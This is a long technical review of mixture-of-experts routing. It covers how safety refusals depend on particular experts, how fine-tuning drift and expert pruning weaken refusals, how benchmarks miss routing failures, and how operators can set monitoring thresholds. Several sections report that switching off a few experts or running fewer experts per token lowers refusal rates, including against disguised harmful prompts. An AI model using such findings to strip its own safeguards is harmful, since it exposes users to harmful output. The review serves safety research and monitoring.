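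They measured drift at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request. Drift doesn't show whether the selected experts changed. With three experts and k = 2, a shift from probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gives a drift of 0.021, but the same two experts are selected. A shift from 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 to 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26 gives a drift of only 0.002 but replaces one of the selected experts. It therefore helps to report the Jaccard overlap of the selected sets as well.

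### Evidence that refusal is concentrated

*SAFEx* (2025) reports that switching off 12 of the 6,144 experts across Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers lowered the model's refusal rate by 22%. To find such experts, the researchers drew several samples of prompts, listed the most active experts in each and kept only those that appeared in every list.

This repeated sampling removes much of the noise that comes from selecting experts on one small batch. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected experts in OLMoE by their frequency differences in each small batch. Between 86% and 96% of the selections fell in the first four of 16 layers, because routing there varied more between batches. Averaged over time, the differences were about equally large in all layers. Repeated sampling can't correct a collection of prompts that is unrepresentative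 as a whole.

*SAFEx* also divides the experts into two groups. The first group is often active both on plain harmful requests and on versions reworded to get past the model's safeguards, and supposedly detects harm. The second is often active only on the plain versions, and supposedly controls the refusal. These labels are less certain than the effect of switching experts off. Harmless prompts produced patterns similar to those for plain harmful requests, so some of the supposed detectors may be often active on any text. The counts also include tokens that the model generated, so some "control" experts may just process the usual wording of a refusal.

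Twelve experts are 0.2% of the total, but they may receive more than 0.2% of routing assignments. An expert selected for every token receives one eighth of its layer's assignments, so 12 such experts could receive up to 3.1% of all assignments. A fair control would switch off randomly chosen experts that receive the same share of assignments.

Siddiky and colleagues included such a control, and their results for the same model suggest that refusal is less concentrated in a few experts. The unmodified model refused 94 of 100 harmful requests. Switching off ten experts reduced refusals by four when they chose the experts by frequency difference and by one when they chose by sensitivity. When they switched off 57 experts chosen by sensitivity, the model still refused 74 requests. The two studies used different prompts and selection rules, so the number of experts that refusal depends on is not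 a fixed property of a model.

### Few large experts and many small ones

Models with many small experts might be expected to concentrate safety behaviour more than models with a few large ones. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They recorded routing at the last five tokens of each prompt, first counting only the highest-scoring expert in each layer and then all k selected experts. The entropies of the frequency differences, without a system prompt, were:

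| Model | Experts per layer | k | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all k experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

The values depend on how the calculation groups or normalises the differences, so comparing the models is more informative than the values themselves. When the calculation counts only the top expert, the differences look much more concentrated in the two models with smaller experts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's few large experts have to be more versatile.

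However, much of the contrast comes from counting only one expert per layer, which leaves out half of Mixtral's selections but seven eighths of OLMoE's. With all k experts included, the gap between the two models shrinks from 1.51 to 0.35, and it disappears when both models receive a longer system prompt with safety guidelines. In GPT-OSS-20B, the top expert had only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so which expert ranked first mattered little.

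Siddiky and colleagues also found no simple link with expert size. They counted how many experts it took to cover 90% of the routing. Harmful prompts needed fewer than harmless ones in all five models they tested. The difference was 2.0% of all experts in Mixtral and 7.3% in OLMoE, but only 2.2% in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 small experts per layer, nearly as many as OLMoE. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so part of each difference may reflect topic or style.

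### Routing follows topic more than intent

Matched prompts can separate the effects of intent and topic on routing. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on roughly the same subject. For example, a plan to break into a government database became a plan to protect one. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence in routing was 0.10 within matched pairs, 0.24 between random pairs of harmful requests and 0.23 between random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the topic therefore affected routing more than changing the intent did.

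The paper shows seven matched pairs but doesn't say how many there are in total. Some pairs also change the topic, such as a request about interfering in a marriage that became one about courtship, so the figure of 0.10 probably overstates the effect of intent. The comparison also needs pairs that differ by as many words but have the same intent, because without them it's unclear whether intent accounts for any of the 0.10.

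In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. Routing diverged by 0.005 to 0.043 between the two answers, and by 0.031 to 0.349 between refusals of different requests. A model can apparently use much the same experts whether it refuses or complies.

These results are evidence against separate routes for harmful requests, but they don't show whether refusal depends on a few experts. The divergence is an average over layers and tokens, so it can be small even if the route changes completely in one layer. An expert that runs for both harmful and harmless requests could also produce the output that makes the model refuse. Zhang and colleagues accept that some experts may be linked to particular behaviours.

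Mixtral also shows only modest separation between the experts used for harmful and harmless prompts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten prompts of each kind. Of the model's 256 experts, 216 counted as shared by frequency and 245 by sensitivity. Covering 80% of the routing took 174 experts for harmful prompts and 176 for harmless ones. Within individual layers, however, routing was spread slightly more widely for harmful prompts.

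Ten prompts per group are too few to identify the remaining experts reliably. Using frequency, Siddiky counted an expert as preferring one group if its average load differed between the groups by at least 0.05, a threshold chosen by inspecting the data. If each prompt had 20 tokens and the router chose experts at random, about five of the 256 experts would pass that threshold by chance. If the tokens were also grouped into neighbouring pairs, with both tokens in a pair sent to the same experts, about 26 would pass. In the data, 40 passed, so chance may account for many of them.

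Siddiky concludes that refusal in Mixtral is distributed. Switching off five experts reduced refusals by 10 or 12 out of 100, depending on the selection method, but the unmodified model's count also differed by 10 between the two runs (24 and 34). These were experts that the model used more on harmless prompts. The later study by Siddiky and colleagues switched off experts that the model used more on harmful prompts, and refusals in Mixtral also fell. Whether an expert is used more on harmful or harmless prompts is therefore a poor guide to its role in refusing.

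### Frequency and sensitivity identify different experts

In that later study, published in October 2026, Siddiky and colleagues used both measures to rank the experts of five models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They then switched off small groups of experts and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. With equal numbers of experts switched off, the groups chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than those chosen by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random groups in all 25. When they also matched the number of experts switched off in each layer, sensitivity did better in 23 comparisons and tied in two.

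These 25 comparisons carry less weight than 25 independent experiments, because they come from five models with five overlapping groups each. The OLMoE result is still hard to dismiss, because refusals fell from 34 to nine with the largest group chosen by sensitivity but rose with every group chosen by frequency. A monitor that tracked only the experts with the largest frequency differences could therefore miss those that matter for refusing.

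Marbut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They estimated how strongly each expert's output affected the probability that a response would begin with a refusal. The rank correlation between this estimate and the frequency difference ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across three models and three system prompts, so the frequency difference barely predicted an expert's effect on refusal.

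Liang and colleagues found much closer agreement in OLMoE. They compared the top 128 experts by frequency difference with the top 128 by a gradient-based attribution method. The Jaccard overlap was 0.58 to 0.66 (about 94 to 102 shared experts), compared with 0.07 expected by chance. But their frequency measure compared harmful requests that the model refused with disguised versions that it answered. Matching the requests removes much of the difference in topic, which probably helps the two measures agree. The gradient method was also different, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. A frequency measure may be useful only when the prompts are well matched.

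Some evidence suggests that concentrated routing makes refusal easier to disrupt. In the October study, models whose routing was more concentrated on harmful than on harmless prompts tended to lose more refusals (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation is based on five models and has a p-value of 0.083, and Siddiky and colleagues present it as exploratory.

### Running fewer experts can weaken refusals

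Refusal can also be fragile even when it doesn't depend on a few special experts. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept only about two thirds of the selected experts for each token, a common way to speed up a model. They tested nine models on 472 harmful requests, each with and without added text that told the model not to refuse.

With that text, the share of requests that received a harmful answer rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Rerunning the unmodified models in a different prompt order changed the share by at most 2.75 points, so the increases are larger than the noise. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

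This change removes the lowest-scoring selected experts, whichever they are, so its effect isn't evidence that a fixed set of experts controls refusal. The weighting of the experts may partly explain the increase. None of the three models with a clear increase rescales the remaining experts' weights to keep their total constant, so removing experts also reduces the total weight. But two other models without rescaling showed no significant increase, so weighting can't be the whole explanation.

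The timing of the change is clearer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the usual experts on the prompt and the first generated token, then fewer experts on later tokens, and at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. Researchers measuring safety-related routing should therefore report the prompt and the start of the answer separately, because averaging over a long answer could hide a change in those parts.

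### Does routing drift cause a loss of safety?

Fine-tuning changes routing without anyone intending it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on about 5,500 ordinary instructions or on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. In all three models, safety routing drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together during training. Both rose even with the ordinary data, but much more with the mix that included harmful examples.

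The strong correlation is weak evidence of cause, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The small p-values that Kim and colleagues report also overstate the evidence, because successive checkpoints of one model are not independent observations.

They also changed the drift directly by penalising it on 100 harmful requests during fine-tuning. After training on the mixed data, 62% of OLMoE's answers to harmful requests were unsafe without the penalty and 5% with it, while its summarisation score hardly changed (49.3 and 48.9). In five larger models trained on purely harmful examples, the penalty reduced the unsafe share from 67–84% to 2–8%.

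This is much better evidence than the correlation, but the penalty may preserve more than the routes. Router scores depend on each token's vector, so training can keep the scores stable by keeping the vectors for harmful requests close to their original values. Those vectors could preserve refusals even if the routes had little effect.

Forcing a model to use particular routes tests their effect more directly. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters so that the model would resist three kinds of disguised harmful request, which raised the share of harmless answers from 10–47% to 99–100%. When they forced the fine-tuned model to process the prompts using its routes from before fine-tuning, the share fell to 54–61%. Restoring those routes removed between half and three quarters of the improvement.

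Routing therefore probably contributed to safety in this model, but forcing the original routes also paired retrained experts with routes they hadn't been trained on, which could disrupt the answers on its own. A second model, retrained by a method that changed only selected experts and kept routes close to the original, lost only four to six points in the same test. Forcing the original routes disturbed this model less because its routes had changed less, so it is not a full control. A better control would force random routes that differ from the model's current routes as much as the original ones do.

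In another test, on the second model, returning the selected experts to their original parameters reduced the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to equally many random experts left it at 92%. Liang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the selected experts are necessary for safety. But this reasoning is circular, because the training had changed those same experts and restoring them largely undid it. The result shows where the method stored the improvement, but it doesn't establish where an ordinary model stores its ability to refuse.

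A large drift in routing also doesn't show that refusals have weakened, though it is a reason to retest them. The fully fine-tuned OLMoE drifted further from its original routing than the second model did, but it became far safer than the original. To test whether drift weakens refusals, researchers could take a model that refuses less after fine-tuning and force it to use the original routes, then force the original model to use the drifted ones.

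## Why standard benchmarks miss routing failures

Most published benchmarks score a model's answers or its speed, and either can stay the same while the routing gets worse. For example, a model can refuse every request in a safety test but depend on a few experts to do so. The score wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't record which experts ran. If a score does fall, it doesn't show whether routing was the cause.

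### Accuracy averages dilute local failures

Accuracy benchmarks measure the share of questions a model answers correctly. Widely used ones such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) consist of clearly written questions in English. Speed doesn't affect the score, so overload goes unnoticed unless a capacity limit drops some assignments. Unstable routing also goes unnoticed if the model happens to answer correctly for the one wording in the test.

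Unequal treatment often affects the average score only slightly. If a failure affects a share s of the questions and lowers accuracy on them by d, the average falls by s × d. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 200 of them in a minority language, and a routing fault lowers accuracy in that language from 70% to 40%. If accuracy on the other questions stays at 70%, the average falls to 69.4%. This drop of 0.6 points is easy to dismiss as noise because the average has a standard error of about 0.46 points. Scored separately, the 200 minority-language questions show a drop of 30 points with a standard error of about three.

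Averaging over tokens dilutes failures in the same way. If misrouting affects 1% of tokens and cuts the probability of the correct next token on them by 63%, cross-entropy loss rises by about 1 nat on those tokens but by only 0.01 nats on average. The misrouting could still ruin many answers if the affected tokens are the low-confidence ones, where a solution can most easily go wrong.

An accuracy benchmark may not reveal even that one expert in every layer has stopped working. *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removed the least-used expert from every layer of fine-tuned models and measured the change in average accuracy. OLMoE lost between 3.6 and 5.5 percentage points, depending on how it had been fine-tuned, but the accuracy of the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE never changed by more than 0.3 points.

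### Safety scores describe one set of routes

Safety benchmarks send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and measure how often it refuses, or how harmful its answers are according to a classifier. The model normally runs with its default settings, so the score doesn't show how often it would refuse if its routing changed.

Two models could each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests and get the same published score, even if switching off ten particular experts would leave one refusing 90 and the other only 40. In Qwen1.5-MoE, running fewer experts per token made harmful answers more common, which the full model's score would not have shown.

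Sending each request alone also hides failures that depend on the rest of the batch, such as tokens dropped because other users' requests have filled an expert to its capacity limit.

Small prompt sets often miss rare failures. If a routing fault makes a model comply with one harmful request in 1,000, a random set of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a request. Even if the model refuses all 300, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%.

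### Speed results depend on the text

Speed benchmarks measure how many tokens a system produces per second, how long users wait for the first token, and how fast the rest follows. A test that measures only speed can't detect a poor choice of experts, because an unsuitable expert takes as long as a suitable one. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) describe a comparable fault, unrelated to routing, in the serving program SGLang, which put stored prompt data in the wrong places. The model retrieved only two of 128 planted facts, but they point out that a speed test would have recorded a fast result.

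Overload affects speed, but the amount of overload a test produces depends on its text. Many speed tests use random tokens because they are easy to generate at any length. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) compared random tokens with real text on GPT-OSS 120B, using batches of 32 prompts with about 8,000 tokens each. In the middle layer that the paper examined closely, real text used the experts fairly evenly, while random tokens used some much more than others. In some layers, random tokens left 20–30% of the experts unused. The model has 128 experts per layer and selects four per token, so each batch made about a million assignments per layer, an average of 8,000 per expert. Chance can't explain why 26 to 38 experts received none.

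The prompts were less random than the name suggests. The vLLM script picks a random starting point in the tokenizer's vocabulary and takes the entries that follow in order. The resulting prompts contain little repetition, unlike the text used in stress tests, but they also concentrate the routing.

Random tokens also distorted the measured speed. SPEED-Bench mainly tests speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With this method, random prompts made throughput look 23% higher on average than real text did. Abramovich and colleagues say this happened mainly because the large model often answered the meaningless text with a stock reply asking what the user wanted, which the small model could easily predict. In one example, each check yielded 3.44 tokens, compared with an average of 2.25 on real prompts.

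A gap in generation speed remained without speculative decoding, and they attribute it to unrealistic expert routing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They counted the active experts while the model read the prompts, but measured the gap while it wrote its replies. They also ran GPT-OSS 120B on a single processor, so no processor had to wait for another. On one processor, concentrated routing can speed up generation because fewer weights need loading, but across many processors it slows the reading of prompts. Random tokens can therefore make a system look faster or slower than it would be in normal use.

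*ISER-MoE* provides evidence of the slowdown. It recorded how DeepSeek-V4-Pro routed different kinds of text before any load balancing, and calculated R for eight processors. The last column of the table gives the times calculated from the paper's formula, 513 + 1,051R microseconds.

| Text | R, average over 61 layers | Estimated time per layer (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, instruction following, scientific coding and agentic coding | 1.40–1.45 | 1,984–2,037 |
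| GSM8K | 1.69 | 2,289 |
| Random tokens | 2.00 | 2,615 |

Raising R from 1.4 to 2.0 therefore adds about 32% to the expert computation time. The formula covers only that computation, so the total wait for a first token would grow by a smaller percentage.

A team that tests only with random tokens won't learn how fast its system will be for users or how slow it could become, because random tokens are neither normal traffic nor a designed worst case. Their R of 2.00 is higher than for any of the five ordinary workloads but below the ceiling of 8 for eight processors.

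### Real text does not remove the problem

The high R for GSM8K shows that the choice of real text matters too. The average also hides large differences between layers. On the agentic coding sessions, where a model works through a programming task over many steps, R ranged from 1.13 in the most balanced layer to 2.51 in the least. No two workloads shared more than one of their five most imbalanced layers. An operator who adds copies of experts only in the layers that one benchmark overloads could therefore miss the layers that other traffic overloads.

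The text also affects how useful a defence looks. *ISER-MoE* tests a method that copies busy experts for each batch. On eight processors, the method raised throughput by 17.4% on GSM8K but only 7.2% on agentic prompts. Routing may not explain the whole difference, because the system had already processed about 95% of the agentic prompts' tokens in earlier turns and could reuse the results.

Some speed tests may leave out routing imbalance altogether. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, has a test mode that forces perfectly even routing, so its answers are meaningless. Throughput in this mode was 13.5% higher on GSM8K and 6.0% higher on agentic prompts than with the model's own routing and no load balancing. Anyone publishing a speed figure should therefore state whether the test used the model's own router.

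Real conversations overload experts. *MoEless* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found strongly skewed expert loads in Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE on two collections of user conversations. A speed test on such text includes the delay caused by overload, but its score doesn't separate that delay from others.

Occasional overload is even harder to see. If one batch in 200 takes five times as long as the others, every user in that batch has to wait, but the average batch time rises by only 2%, and the median and 99th percentile stay the same.

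### What current speed benchmarks use

InferenceMAX (now InferenceX), a public speed benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, used vLLM's random prompts, according to Abramovich and colleagues. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test based on 393 recorded coding sessions, and kept the older tests with fixed prompt lengths.

AgentX has realistic request patterns but not real text. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the published sessions keep the length and timing of each request and show which parts repeat earlier ones. SemiAnalysis removed the prompts, code and tool output to protect privacy, and the test program fills the gaps with synthetic coding tokens.

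Synthetic text distorts speculative decoding, so SemiAnalysis sets the number of accepted draft tokens to values measured with SPEED-Bench. The methodology describes no similar correction for routing. Forcing the routes would be harder to justify, because the right routes depend on the real text that the synthetic text replaces.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the substitute text doesn't greatly distort average load. The agentic sessions in *ISER-MoE* come from the same published dataset, so their R must also describe substitute text. It was about 1.45, close to the values for exam questions, instruction following and scientific coding, which are real text. But without the original sessions, nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check whether the original text kept the same experts and layers busy. The same caveat applies to the average R of 1.44 per forward pass, since 91% of the tokens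 in the mixed trace behind it came from these sessions.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results for their own hardware, now covers mixture-of-experts models. MLCommons (2026), which runs it, added GPT-OSS 120B in version 6.0 and a new test of DeepSeek-R1 with strict latency limits. AMD's published instructions for reproducing its entries, including the one for GPT-OSS 120B, involve downloading a reference dataset. A shared dataset makes the entries comparable, but the GSM8K result shows that it may not load the experts the way other traffic would. MLCommons should therefore publish R for MLPerf's datasets alongside the speed results.

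*AA-AgentPerf*, a newer speed test from Artificial Analysis, covers part of the gap. Its simulated agents replay real coding sessions in which a model reasons, calls tools and edits code over many turns. This should produce more realistic routing than random tokens do, at least for coding. The published results compare throughput per megawatt with output speed, so they don't show which experts were heavily used or whether the router chose suitable ones.

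### What MoE-Bench adds and leaves out

MoE-Bench is the benchmark that comes closest to combining the different kinds of measurement. Qiu and colleagues used it to compare ways of training and fine-tuning models based on OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. It records the entropy of expert loads, how often experts run together, and how much accuracy falls without the least-used experts and with random routing. Six standard tasks test knowledge and reasoning, and three automatic tools rate the harmfulness of answers to three sets of prompts.

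Applying all these measures to the same models can reveal a training method that evens out load but makes answers worse or less safe. The experiments with altered routing are better evidence than load figures alone because they show whether the choice of experts affects the answers.

However, random routing is too harsh a test for comparing good routers. It lowered the average accuracy of the fine-tuned models by about 31 points for OLMoE and 30 for DeepSeekMoE, leaving both at 34–35%. Guessing on the five tasks in the fine-tuning results would score 35%. Random routing evidently reduced both models to guessing, so their "specialisation" scores are roughly their ordinary accuracy minus 35 points. Replacing only one or two of each token's experts could reveal differences between routers.

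Similarly, most of the small models that Qiu and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 36–38% on six tasks where guessing would score 33%, which makes it hard to tell good routing from bad.

They mainly recommend fine-tuning the whole model and freezing the router halfway through. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised OLMoE's average accuracy from 65.16% to 65.35% and its load entropy from 5.688 to 5.703 bits, out of a possible 6. They describe the improvements as significant but write in an appendix, more convincingly, that no fine-tuning method meaningfully changed the load and specialisation measures. Some of the tables also contain errors. All the OLMoE accuracy and load results for three router learning rates are identical to those for three ways of freezing parts of the model, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

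The safety findings come mainly from OLMoE, because DeepSeekMoE's harm ratings were low with every fine-tuning method tested. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic tools raise false alarms and have a limited ability to interpret context.

MoE-Bench misses most failures that depend on how people use a model. Its efficiency measures include no timings, so they can't show how long processors wait for each other. All six tasks are in English, and none uses repetitive or noisy inputs. The benchmark reports one load figure per model, which can hide a poorly balanced layer or a difference in load between harmful and harmless prompts. It also doesn't test whether a model still refuses harmful requests when its routing changes.

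### What closed services and model reports reveal

A closed interface returns no routing data, so a client can record only each token and its arrival time. SPEED-Bench's test program, for example, computes its measures from the number of tokens in each piece of a response and the time each piece arrives.

Clients of a closed service may not know exactly what the model read. According to SemiAnalysis, they can't observe the provider's chat templates, its own tokenizer, server-side tools or encrypted reasoning. A tester therefore couldn't reconstruct the routes from the visible text, even with a copy of the router.

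Outside testers can still compare accuracy between languages, repeat questions with typos, and time unusual prompts. These tests can find symptoms of a routing failure but can't establish the cause, since scarce training data or a long queue can produce the same symptoms. Routing could also get worse without any visible effect until traffic changes.

Some developers report routing statistics. Hernanz cites two examples, for Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2.6, but both concern overload during training, and two examples don't show how common such reporting is. A user choosing between models would also need figures for the finished model, broken down by layer and language, along with the text and number of tokens used to measure them.

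When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can measure much of this themselves, as Jin and colleagues did for Kimi K3. But they can't tell from the weights how a particular service places and copies the experts, whether it limits their capacity, or what traffic it receives. So only the operator knows the value of R in that service and the delay that results.

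## Choosing indicators and setting alarm thresholds

An operator with full access to the routing data can compute dozens of measures for every layer, far more than anyone can watch. An indicator is a measure that the operator tracks over time, with a threshold that triggers action. Few routing measures can be used as indicators without modification.

### What makes a measure usable

Each indicator should identify one specific failure. An engineer can't tell what to fix from a falling "routing health score", but an indicator showing that one processor is delaying the batch suggests checking how the experts are placed across processors. There should also be evidence that the failure harms someone. Processor imbalance meets this standard when the model is reading prompts, because the wait grows fairly directly with the imbalance. Differences in routing between languages are a weaker candidate,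 since some languages need their own experts.

To set a threshold, the operator has to know how much the measure varies by chance. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 384 experts per layer, of which the router selects eight for each token. Its developers generally consider a layer's balance healthy if the least-used expert receives more than 0.7 times as many tokens as the median expert. If the router chose at random, this ratio would be about 0.7 with 4,096 independent tokens and about 0.98 with a million. The cut-off therefore means little without the number of tokens.

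Values also have to be comparable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the busiest expert received 1.04 times its fair share at the end of pretraining, averaged over layers. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* uses the worst layer at each step. It reports one MaxVio for all the tokens in a training step and another for the smaller batches that processors handle together. Adding one to MaxVio turns it into a multiple of fair share, like the Beam figure, but figures from the two reports still can't be compared.

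The remaining criteria are that an indicator should be easy to measure and hard to game. Counting assignments takes almost no computation, but testing alternative routes requires the model's weights and a modified program. An indicator can be gamed if it can improve while the failure remains. For example, a method that LMSYS describes sends the shared expert's work to less busy processors without changing the router's choices. This increases speed and lowers processor imbalance (R) but leaves any routing bias in place, so R is a poor indicator of that bias.

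| Concern | Candidate indicator | Access needed | Main blind spot | Outcome measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert load | MaxVio and utilisation, worst and median layer | Counts per expert and layer | Experts that are busy but useless | Prediction error on a fixed set of texts |
| Processor load | R per forward pass | Counts and expert placement | Poor choice of experts | Time to first token |
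| Group gaps | Routing divergence between matched texts | Selections labelled by group | Whether the difference does harm | Accuracy for each group on the same questions |
| Route quality | Error added by swapping in the next-ranked expert | Weights and control over routes | Near-duplicate experts, which make swaps look harmless | Accuracy on new problems |
| Stability | Jaccard overlap after a harmless edit | Selections for both versions | A collapsed router, which scores perfectly | Share of answers that change or become wrong |
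| Worst-case delay | Time to first token alongside repetitive requests | A separate test deployment | Overload from inputs outside the test | Late requests and changed answers |
| Safety drift | Change in routing on fixed harmful requests | Router scores before and after the update | Lost refusals without a change in routes | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests |

Only the two load indicators need continuous monitoring. The model's weights don't change between releases, so group gaps, route quality and safety drift need measuring only when a new version comes out. Stability needs retesting whenever the model or its numerical precision changes, and worst-case delay needs retesting whenever the hardware or expert placement changes.

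### Setting a threshold from reference traffic

For reference traffic, the operator needs a fixed set of requests to replay and a record of several weeks of live use. If an alarm goes off on live traffic but the replayed requests give the same indicator values as before, users are probably sending different text. If the replayed values have changed too, the cause is in the model or the serving system.

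Each layer needs its own baseline. In a large model that Hernanz trained with the Muon optimiser, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 2.2 to 2.7 times its fair share late in training. With AdamW, a more common optimiser, the figure was 1.07. A threshold of 1.5 would trigger constantly on the Muon model, and a threshold of 3 would miss a large change in the AdamW model.

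Workloads also need separate baselines. *Relax Within, Balance Across* reports that changing only the image resolution shifted one model's load imbalance more than fivefold. Wei and colleagues found that expert loads during prompt reading varied between subject areas and layers, and even from one forward pass to the next.

Once the baselines exist, a simple threshold is a high percentile of the normal values, such as the 99th. Each value should be computed over about the same number of tokens, or quiet hours will trigger alarms by chance. A value above this threshold is unusual but may be harmless. When the link between the indicator and harm is known, it is better to set the threshold at the point where the harm becomes unacceptable. With the timing formula from *ISER-MoE*, an operator who normally sees an R of 1.44 and can accept expert layers that are 10% slower would set the threshold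 at about 1.63.

Baselines need to be replaced when the deployment or the model changes. vLLM (2026) describes a command that changes the number of processors in a running deployment. This changes R but not expert load, so only R needs a new baseline. A new model version needs new baselines for every indicator. But if the operator accepts each new baseline without checking it, slow deterioration will never trigger an alarm. The operator should first compare the new values with those of the last version that passed its quality tests.

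### Counting false alarms

If a model has 61 mixture-of-experts layers and each is checked hourly, there are 61 × 24 = 1,464 checks a day. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, the operator gets about 15 false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. To average one false alarm every ten days, the rate must be one in 14,640 checks, or about 0.007%. Checking five workloads separately would lower the required rate to about 0.0014%.

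Such a threshold is hard to set directly. If one layer is checked hourly, an event that occurs once in 14,640 checks would appear about once in 20 months, so a few weeks of records aren't enough to estimate the threshold.

One solution is to combine the layers into a single hourly value. Each hour, the operator measures how far each layer's value is from that layer's normal median, in units of its normal spread, and keeps only the largest distance. That leaves 240 checks in ten days, so one false alarm in that period corresponds to a rate of about 0.4% per check. Six weeks of data contain about 1,000 hourly values, of which about four would exceed the threshold, enough to estimate it roughly. This method also accounts for layers that tend to become unbalanced together.

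Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two high readings in a row. If successive hours were independent, this would cut a false-alarm rate of 0.8% per check to about 0.006% per pair. Successive hours are rarely independent, because an unusual batch job can run all morning, so the operator should count how many alarms the rule would have produced on the recorded traffic. The rule also delays real alarms by an hour.

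A threshold that produces few false alarms may also miss real failures. The operator can check for this by injecting a known fault into the test deployment, such as replacing 5% of requests with repetitive text, and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### What training and serving software already logs

Training software mostly logs expert load. In OLMo-core, an open training program, *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router* computes the balancing loss, a penalty on large router scores, and the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average. Each process counts only its own tokens, and the log keeps the highest ratio from any process. Adding processes can therefore raise the logged ratio by chance, even if the router is the same.

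NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.load_balance_metrics* describes per-layer expert loads, the share of experts that received no tokens, and the effective number of experts divided by the total number. The page gives 0 as the value of this last ratio for a collapsed router. But if a router selects eight of 128 experts for each token, the ratio can't fall below 8/128, or about 0.06, so an alarm set at 0.05 would never go off. The tracker in NVIDIA's *core.transformer.moe.moe_logging* collects measures for each layer, combines them across processors and sends them to standard charting tools.

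Serving software collects similar data, mainly to decide where to place experts. According to vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, the software gathers load statistics when its load balancer is on but does not log balance by default. The logged figure is the average load divided by the maximum, so a higher value means better balance, the reverse of R.

These statistics have gaps when used for monitoring. By default, vLLM rebalances every 3,000 steps using loads from the last 1,000. vLLM's *eplb state* explains that the program doesn't record loads from earlier steps in each period, because the balancer wouldn't use them. A burst of overload in the first 2,000 steps of a period would therefore not appear in the statistics.

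An older version of vLLM also summed its load figures over layers, which can hide one badly balanced layer. The version for Ascend chips avoids this by calculating the ratio of peak to average load for each layer and logging the mean and maximum, according to vLLM's documentation.

NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* describes a tool for recording expert use in SGLang at an adjustable level of detail. SGLang's *production metrics* covers the corresponding performance measures, including time to first token and time per output token. One version of time per output token gives every request equal weight, which suits alarms better than an average over tokens because long answers dominate that average.

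The operator can't measure group gaps, stability or safety drift from load logs, because those tests need labelled or paired inputs. The operator has to run them as separate jobs.

A perfect load score may only mean that the router was switched off. The benchmark settings in AMD's *mega moe* discard the router's decisions and give every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and OLMo-core has a similar option. Exactly equal token counts on real traffic should therefore trigger an alarm.

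### Published thresholds and evidence of harm

Motif Technologies gives the most complete set of published thresholds. Besides using a ratio of 0.7 for healthy token counts, it treats a ratio below 0.3 as likely starvation. It also compares the size of each expert's output weights with the median, to catch experts that receive tokens but contribute little. The layer is usually healthy if the smallest is above 0.8 times the median, while a sharp fall below 0.5 times the median suggests that an expert is dying.

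To detect duplicate experts, Motif Technologies averages each expert's output over the tokens routed to it and compares the averages. A cosine similarity below 0.5 is typically healthy, and one above 0.8 indicates severe redundancy. This test could miss two identical experts if they receive different tokens, because their average outputs can then differ.

When routing in a layer collapsed, the developers replaced its router and selection offsets with those of a stable neighbouring layer and saw no further collapse afterwards. That supports monitoring in general, but it doesn't show that 0.3 is a better threshold than 0.2 or 0.4. The report presents the thresholds as rules of thumb and doesn't measure how much a model's answers worsen when it crosses them.

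Hernanz's training runs come closer to linking a threshold with harm. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 between a layer's largest and smallest offsets can override any difference in score. Runs of the large model had 18 sudden jumps in prediction error. At the logged step nearest each jump, the gap in the first mixture-of-experts layer was at least 1 in 17 cases and 0.992 in the other. But setting an alarm on this gap would also require knowing how often it reaches 1 without a jump, and the jumps harm training rather than users.

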